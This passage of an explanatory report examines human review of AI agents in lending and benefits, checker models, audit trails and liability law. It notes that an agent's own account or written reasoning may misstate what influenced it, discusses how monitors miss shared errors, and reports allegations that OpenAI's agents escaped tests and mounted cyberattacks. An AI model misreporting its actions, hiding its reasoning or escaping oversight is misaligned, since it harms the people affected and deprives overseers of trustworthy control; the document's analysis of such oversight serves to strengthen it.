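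Caseworkers have done better. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in an American child protection service, with a sample of 4,681. Some of the workers who decided which reports to investigate could see an algorithm's assessment. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the service investigated fewer Black families. The workers didn't follow the algorithm mechanically, and the researchers calculate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone.

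This is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory studies, because it measured what happened to real children. But the workers made the decisions themselves and used the algorithm as one more piece of information. Marta gets a finished decision with reasons attached, which probably makes it harder for her to think independently.

There is less evidence about programmers. A 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that experienced developers who supervised coding agents often assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but a reviewer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted the late-fee code that treats every month as having 30 days.

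### Review that makes a faulty system acceptable

Requiring human reviewers may do more harm than not requiring them if they catch too little. The researcher Ben Green argued this in 2022, saying that people can't do what oversight policies expect of them and that the policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). An agency that could never defend letting software refuse benefits can defend it by having an official sign each refusal, and can blame that official when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

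Michigan's unemployment system gives this argument some support, because many of its fraud findings were wrong even when officials had taken part. The child protection trial counts against the claim that people can't do the job, because workers and software together protected children better than the workers had alone.

But the trial also fits Green's proposed remedy, institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its reviewers can catch the errors. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A randomised trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for. His remedy would be excessive for a tool that sorts letters into folders, but it seems reasonable for one that can stop someone's income.

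Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. In their account, an agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to approve steps again and again, understands the work less well over time, and is least prepared when something unusual happens.

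This is a position paper, which means it argues for a view and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its claims have better support than others:

- Experiments support the claim that people anchor on a machine's answer, and that some designs make them think harder.
- Evidence of skill loss comes mainly from observational studies, such as the one on colonoscopies, and from people's own accounts. The paper also cites a study that measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which it calls initial evidence.
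- For approval fatigue with agents, it relies largely on companies' guidance, developers' reports and older research on other kinds of automation.
- Nobody seems to have tested its most worrying claim, which is that tired reviewers could make the agents themselves worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

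The central claim is therefore plausible but unproven for agents. To test it, researchers would have to measure how many errors the same reviewers catch before and after several months of supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

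### Ways to improve review

A lender can prevent anchoring by having Marta judge the file before she sees the agent's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that force people to think first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Judging whole files first would also take much longer than six minutes each. It would be quicker to ask Marta only the question the decision depends on, such as whether the $450 is a debt, and then show her the agent's view.

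The lender could also ask reviewers to document why they agree as well as why they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also that auditors check a sample of the agreements. Asking for reasons either way removes the extra work that discourages disagreement. It would help little if Marta could pick "figures checked" from a menu, so she might instead have to enter the page of the file that convinced her.

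A lender can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the files they check. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the lender adds 200 files with known errors over a few months and the reviewers catch 100, their true catch rate is probably between 43% and 57%. The lender should also plant correct files to see how often reviewers overrule a good decision. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, because a misspelt name is easier to spot than a misread payment. The lender must use invented applicants so that no real person is sent a wrong decision.

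Planted errors are better established as a way to measure reviewers' attention than as a way to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may begin to query everything.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If Marta overrules the agent in 1% of files, she may be catching half its errors or overruling it at random. A falling rate could mean the agent has improved or she has stopped reading. The rate is more informative alongside her results on planted errors and the time she spends on each file. If she takes half as long as last month, approves as often and misses more planted errors, the lender has a problem. A rate close to zero also matters legally in the EU, because a court may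 treat the agent as the real decision-maker, as in the SCHUFA case.

None of these methods finds errors that are invisible in the file. To find those, someone has to investigate a random sample of cases from scratch. American states already do this for food benefits. As Chohlas-Wood explains, state auditors draw a random sample of households each month, re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. They can discover a job that the applicant never mentioned. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, so they have a strong reason to act on the results. But the rate covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families that the state wrongly turned away.

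Full re-examination is also slow. If Marta's lender spent an hour on each of ten random files a day, it would have checked 500 files after 50 working days. If ten errors a day were getting past the reviewers, it would expect to find about five in those 500 files, and could then say only that between 0.3% and 2.3% of decisions were wrong. To estimate the error rate for self-employed applicants, or any other group it was worried about, it would need a separate, larger sample of that group.

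Rotation is meant to prevent fatigue and skill loss. Marta might review files for two hours, then decide a few applications without the agent. There is little evidence that this works for reviewers of AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research from other fields. Rotation would also let the lender compare Marta's unaided decisions with the agent's on the same files. If the staff decided 20 files a day by hand at half an hour each, this would take ten hours, a tenth of the lender's current review time.

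### Concentrating on the doubtful cases

The lender could instead use its 100 hours to review the 100 most doubtful files for an hour each. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in files they study this closely. If those 100 files contain 16 of the day's 20 errors, reviewers catch about 13, compared with the ten they would catch by reading every file for six minutes. If the files contain only ten of the errors, reviewers catch eight, which is fewer than they would catch by reading everything. The result depends on how well the lender can pick out the doubtful files, and the agent's own confidence may be a poor guide. For example, an agent that always reads payments to friends as debts may be confident that it has read Leila's file correctly.

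Chohlas-Wood simulated a choice like this using records of American food benefits. In one approach, a statistical model picked cases likely to contain errors, and reviewers searched them. In another, a language model pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Using only the first approach cost about seven times as much as combining the two.

The result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested in practice. The simulation assumes that the language model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that reviewers correct 80% of those, in five minutes each, so 64% of the visible errors get corrected. It assumes that searching without flags takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures and found that the combined method remained cheaper across a wide range. But no language model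 can flag a job that leaves no trace in the documents, so there is good reason to keep the random investigations.

Human judgement seems most valuable in ambiguous cases, as HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of consumer lending. But sending uncertain cases to people can hurt the applicants it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case where a model tentatively approves a loan and the human reviewer refuses it. If reviewers do this more often to applicants from a protected group, that group ends up worse off than with the model alone. The paper relies on scenarios, but the German and Italian staff did bring their own preferences to their choices. A lender could guard against this by requiring a second person to agree before a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal.

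The lender should also consider what happens if a decision is wrong. A card limit that was set too low can be raised the next week, but a family that loses a house because it was wrongly refused a mortgage can't get the house back. If the lender set the conditions for human review in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend, Marta might see every proposed mortgage refusal but only a random sample of the small card applications.

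### Models that check other models

A second model can read all 1,000 files without getting tired. It helps most if it has different information or uses a different method. If the agent works from Leila's bank statement, a checker that also has her letter about the childminder can catch the mistake. Ordinary software that recalculates the agent's sums is also a good check, because it can't misread a letter as a language model might. A copy of the same model with the same file and instructions adds much less, although it can catch random slips.

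If the second model catches 70% of the agent's 20 errors, the lender corrects these, and Marta's team catches half of the rest, only three errors pass. But suppose both models tend to mistake regular payments to friends for debts, and this causes 12 of the 20 errors. The second model misses all 12 and catches 70% of the other eight, so about 14 errors reach Marta's team. The reviewers may also check less carefully once they see that a second model has approved a file.

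| Arrangement | Errors left for the reviewers | Reviewers' assumed catch rate | Errors that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No second model | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Second model with separate errors | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Second model that shares 12 errors | about 14 | 50% | about 7 |
| The same, with less careful reviewers | about 14 | 30% | about 10 |

In the last row, the lender has paid for a second model and is no better off. It could avoid some of this by withholding the second model's conclusion until reviewers have reached their own.

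False alarms can also make reviewers less careful. If the second model wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct files, it raises 49 false alarms a day. It raises at most 14 true ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags are wrong, and Marta may get used to dismissing them.

Different models often seem to make the same errors, at least on the multiple-choice questions that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied. A model can also be consistent without being right. *CredWise* cites a study in which models graded other models' work consistently but did not necessarily agree with people.

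The record in software is more encouraging. The reviewing agents in the Bun translation caught an error that the compiler had accepted, and at the company studied by He and colleagues, the shift to AI review didn't raise the share of changes that developers later undid. But the checking model was only one of several ways to find a fault. Software also has tests, and its users complain when something breaks, whereas a wrongly refused applicant may never do so.

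A lender can measure shared errors by separately giving the agent and the checker the same 1,000 files, whose right answers it knows. Suppose the agent gets 2% wrong and the checker gets 5% wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one file. If both are wrong on ten, the checker will miss roughly half of the agent's errors however often it runs, and the lender should look for what those ten files have in common. The lender would have to repeat the test whenever either supplier changed its model.

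## Reconstructing decisions and assigning liability

Suppose that a year after the lender refused her a loan, Leila learns that it had treated her childminder's wages as a debt, and she complains. By then the vendor that supplies the lender's agent has changed the underlying model twice, and Marta, who approved the refusal, has left the lender. Someone has to find out what happened before anyone can decide who is liable.

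### The record of one refused loan

An investigator would need to know which version of the model handled the file, what instructions it had, which documents it read, which tools it used and what it had permission to do. She would also need to know who approved the refusal and who was answerable for the agent. A record from which an outsider can reconstruct all this is called an audit trail. Leila's might look like this:

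| Time | Event | What the record holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The agent opens the file | The agent's identifier, the model version, version 12 of the lender's instructions, and the name of the head of credit, who answers for the agent |
| 9:01 | It reads the documents | A list showing that it opened the application form, payslips and bank statement, but not Leila's letter about the childminder |
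| 9:02 | It uses its tools | The request to the credit bureau and the reply |
| 9:03 | It adds up her debts | $2,700 a month, or 45% of her income, including $450 to a friend |
| 9:04 | It proposes a refusal | Its permissions: it may propose a refusal but not send one |
| 14:10 | Marta approves | Her name, the five minutes she spent, and the only page she opened, the agent's summary |
| 14:15 | The lender notifies Leila | A copy of the notice |

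The investigator can see from the record within minutes that the agent never opened the letter explaining the payment, and that Marta never opened the bank statement. The lender can then search its other records for refusals that depended on a payment to a friend. Ordinary software has to write these records and store them where the agent can't change them, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

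The lender also has to keep the record long enough. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months. It doesn't mention model versions or prompts. An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that knows of no dispute could lawfully delete her file almost three years before her deadline. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A lender that kept them for only six months would have no logs to show Leila after a year.

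Developers' systems already store much of what an investigator needs to trace a code change, including every version of the code, its author and reviewer, and the test results. They may not store the request the agent worked from, or whether the agent asked which payment date counted for the late fee. The supplier would also need to know when each lender installed the faulty release, because that determines which borrowers to refund. A command sent straight to a live database leaves no pull request, so the database has to keep its own log.

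The record of Grace's benefit decision should show the facts, which version of the regulations applied, who had the legal power to decide, and whether she had a chance to reply. A tribunal that decides her claim afresh mainly needs her medical evidence. A court that reviews whether the decision was lawful may also need to know whether any person or agent opened the letter from her hospital.

### Identifiers, logs and registers

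Chan and colleagues set out the basic tools in 2024. An agent identifier shows a service that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. An activity log records the agent's inputs and actions. The two are useful together because different organisations see different parts of the agent's work. The company that runs the agent can log everything, while a credit bureau sees only the requests it receives. If each request carries an identifier, the bureau can at least tell an investigator whose agent sent it. They also noted that nobody had a method for detecting when an agent had created another agent to do part of its task.

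Technical standards have developed quickly since then. The Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol sets out how they communicate with each other, and products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID manage their identities. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that these systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose an independent registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company, and say the idea still needs to be tested in practice.

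Companies are also starting to keep registers of their own agents. Almost all the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed said a company first needs a list of its agents that shows who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Some also wanted an "agent card" for each one, with its tools, its degree of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC's framework for bank examiners describes a similar inventory, which would link each use of AI to its owner, provider and permissions, but doesn't require one.

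Public registers are less complete. Under the AI Act, providers will have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public bodies, but not private lenders, will have to register that they use them. A refused applicant might therefore find an underwriting system in the database but be unable to tell whether her lender uses it.

### What a record can't settle

If an investigator runs Leila's file through the agent again, the result may differ even if nothing has changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Providers can turn this off, but they often process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change how the computer rounds its numbers. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The credit bureau may also give a different reply a year later.

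If the vendor has retired the old model, the investigator can't repeat the decision. If a new model approves Leila, that shows approval was possible, but not why the old model refused her. A lender could require its vendor to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can complain, or use a model that it can store itself. The investigator could then rerun the old model twenty times to see whether the refusal was a fluke. The original record would still be better evidence of what happened on the day.

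An investigator should rely more on the list of documents the agent opened than on the agent's written reasoning. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. "Decision traces", which include this reasoning, can still help an engineer find a fault, and Elsayed and Jones report that specialists value them above simple logs of inputs and outputs.

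A complete log also duplicates Leila's private information. Her bank statement might reveal donations to a mosque or payments to a therapist, and the lender's staff, its vendor and the model's developer might all hold copies. The lender could reduce the risk by logging only a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and storing the documents separately, where fewer people can open them. If the lender later deleted them, Leila could supply her own copy of the statement, and the investigator could check it against the fingerprint. Her copy would have to be identical to the file the agent read, so a new scan of a paper statement would not match.

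### The nearest person takes the blame

Four parties influenced the refusal. The developer trained the general model. The vendor connected it to loan documents and wrote most of its instructions. The lender chose to use it, set the debt limit and decided how much time reviewers would get. Marta approved the result, and it would be easy to blame her because her name is on the decision.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, called this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human can protect the technology and the company behind it in the same way.

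In a well-known example from 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case fits the idea of a crumple zone even though Vasquez was partly to blame, because she was the only one prosecuted, although Uber had designed her job.

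An audit trail can make this problem worse. Leila's audit trail shows that Marta spent five minutes on the file and skipped the bank statement, but not that her manager expected ten files an hour. If the record also included Marta's workload, her target and how often reviewers caught planted errors, an investigator could see whether she was careless or whether the lender had given her a job that nobody could do well.

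### What current law lets people claim

One of the first rulings on a company's liability for what its AI tells the public came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but they seem unlikely to accept the airline's argument for an AI agent either.

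Leila might still lose. US lenders generally have no duty to lend, so an honest mistake about her debts may give her no claim for damages. She would have a stronger case if the agent made the mistake more often for people of her ethnic group, or if the lender broke the rules on giving reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act she could then recover her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

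Some claimants have sued software vendors. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, after more than 100 of his applications had failed. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. A vendor of AI lending agents could face a similar argument, because Regulation B's definition of a creditor includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions.

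In a newer case, this one against a model developer, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims. Because they concern agents that escaped during the developer's own tests, even a win for California might do little to clarify who pays when a bank's agent misreads a statement.

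The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. If a product contains another company's faulty software, the injured person can claim from both manufacturers.

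The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product lacks legally required logging. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely. Companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

But most errors in lending, software and government work fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own.

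| Harm | Would the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| An agent wrongly refuses a mortgage | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Faulty code charges a late fee | No, for the same reason |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if they have no free backup |
| A faulty update stops a hospital's computers and a patient suffers injury | Possibly, if the patient can link the injury to a defect |

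The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. People will normally have to rely on the national laws that implement them, and these have been slow to arrive. In June only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports. Britain is considering a similar change, and its Law Commission opened a consultation in October. The final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

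A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help with claims under ordinary liability rules. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still depend on national law, as *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains. A refused applicant in the EU can also seek compensation under the GDPR, but only if the lender broke data protection rules and this caused her loss.

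It can be harder to recover money from a government. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for some of its employees' negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the person suing would probably have to show that an official was careless in using it, and the government could reply that choosing the system was a policy judgment. In Britain, Grace would receive her missing payments if she won her appeal. If she had lost her home in the meantime, she would struggle to win damages for that, because British courts have been reluctant to hold that benefits officials owe claimants a duty of care. She could complain to an ombudsman, who can recommend compensation.

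Immunity has limits, though. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court held that people wrongly accused of fraud by the state's unemployment system could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state later settled.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A lender that has to pay may try to recover the money from its vendor. An opinion piece in American Banker says vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. Contracts vary, but under that cap, a vendor that charges $120,000 a year would owe at most $120,000 for a loss of $1 million. The cap binds only the lender and the vendor, so it doesn't reduce what the lender owes its customers. The EU directive also forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person.

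Lenders can negotiate better terms. Mayer Brown advises banks to write into the contract what the agent may do, when it must stop and ask, and which data it may use. The vendor can also promise to report every action outside those limits, even one too small to trigger compensation. This promise could be worth more than a slightly higher liability cap, because someone other than the lender might notice such an action first. A lender might also demand a higher cap, or no cap, for losses caused by a model change that the vendor didn't announce.

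Insurance has become less certain. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, its *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from policies for finished products and completed work. Another excludes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A third, broader form excludes all these kinds of harm. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the forms.

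Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes a wide definition of generative AI, which covers systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model would clearly qualify, but a traditional credit score probably wouldn't. If a lender used both, it could end up in a dispute with its insurer over whether the agent or the score caused a loss.

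Insurance exclusions for AI seem to matter less for lending decisions than American Banker suggests. It warns that the cover banks were relying on may no longer exist, but the affected policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and a wrongful loan refusal usually causes neither. A lender would be more likely to claim on a policy for professional errors. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that such policies, and those for cyberattacks and directors' liability, may still cover some AI losses. The exclusions matter more to a software company whose code runs in hospitals or factories.

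### Four rules for one loss

Suppose a small lender handles 10,000 applications in six months. Its vendor switches to a new model without telling the lender, and the new model counts payments to childminders as debts. As a result, the lender wrongly refuses 200 people, who borrow elsewhere and pay an average of $5,000 more, or $1 million in total.

The lender could have caught the mistake by running each new version on 1,000 old files. If the run cost $1 a file and staff spent half an hour on each of 50 changed answers, at $40 an hour, the test would have cost $2,000. About 20 of the files would have shown the error. The lender didn't know about the change, but its contract could have required that it be notified of changes.

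| Who | What it could have done | Could it pay $1 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Warn customers about changes, though it may not have known how the vendor used the model | Yes |
| Vendor | Run the $2,000 test, or tell the lender about the new model | Perhaps not |
| Lender | Demand notice and run the test | Probably |
| The reviewer | Catch a few of the 200 errors | No |

Under a negligence rule, someone pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If one update in ten caused a loss this large, a $2,000 test would prevent an expected loss of up to $100,000, so skipping it was careless. This assigns liability to the right party, but each victim would have to learn of the model change and prove that it harmed them. Few people would do that for $5,000 unless they could sue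 as a group. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Under strict liability, the lender would pay the full $1 million whether or not it had been careless. The victims would have much less to prove, and the lender would have a strong reason to test. But if the contract capped the vendor's liability at $120,000, the vendor would bear only 12% of the loss, even though it had changed the model. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also deter organisations that can't manage or insure the risk from using agents. And if the rule applied to agents but not to human underwriters, a lender might keep a human process that wrongly refused 400 people, because its mistakes would cost the lender less.

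Mandatory insurance would ensure that victims got paid even if the lender went bankrupt. It would still need a liability rule, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Suppose 50 lenders each have a 2% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer would expect to pay $1 million a year and could charge each lender $20,000 plus a share of its costs. But if all 50 used the same model, they might all make the same mistake in the same year, and the insurer would owe $50 million. Correlated errors could therefore make insurance expensive or impossible to buy, unless the insurer limited how many of its customers relied on one model.

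Naming an officer responsible for each agent might prevent losses, even though the officer couldn't compensate the victims. American Banker asks whether banks could name the individual, rather than the committee or function, accountable for each agent. Britain already has a similar rule for senior bankers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. His fine was far smaller than the bank's, but it gave senior managers at other banks a reason to check their own suppliers.

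These rules work better in combination. If lenders were strictly liable for repeated errors by agents and human staff alike, victims wouldn't have to investigate the model, and lenders would have no reason to prefer the less accurate process. A vendor that changed a model without notice could be required to reimburse the lender's full loss, with insurance to cover what a small company can't pay. The lender's head of credit could be held responsible for the agent if she had the power to block an update and the budget to test it. Without that power, she would be in much the same position as Marta.
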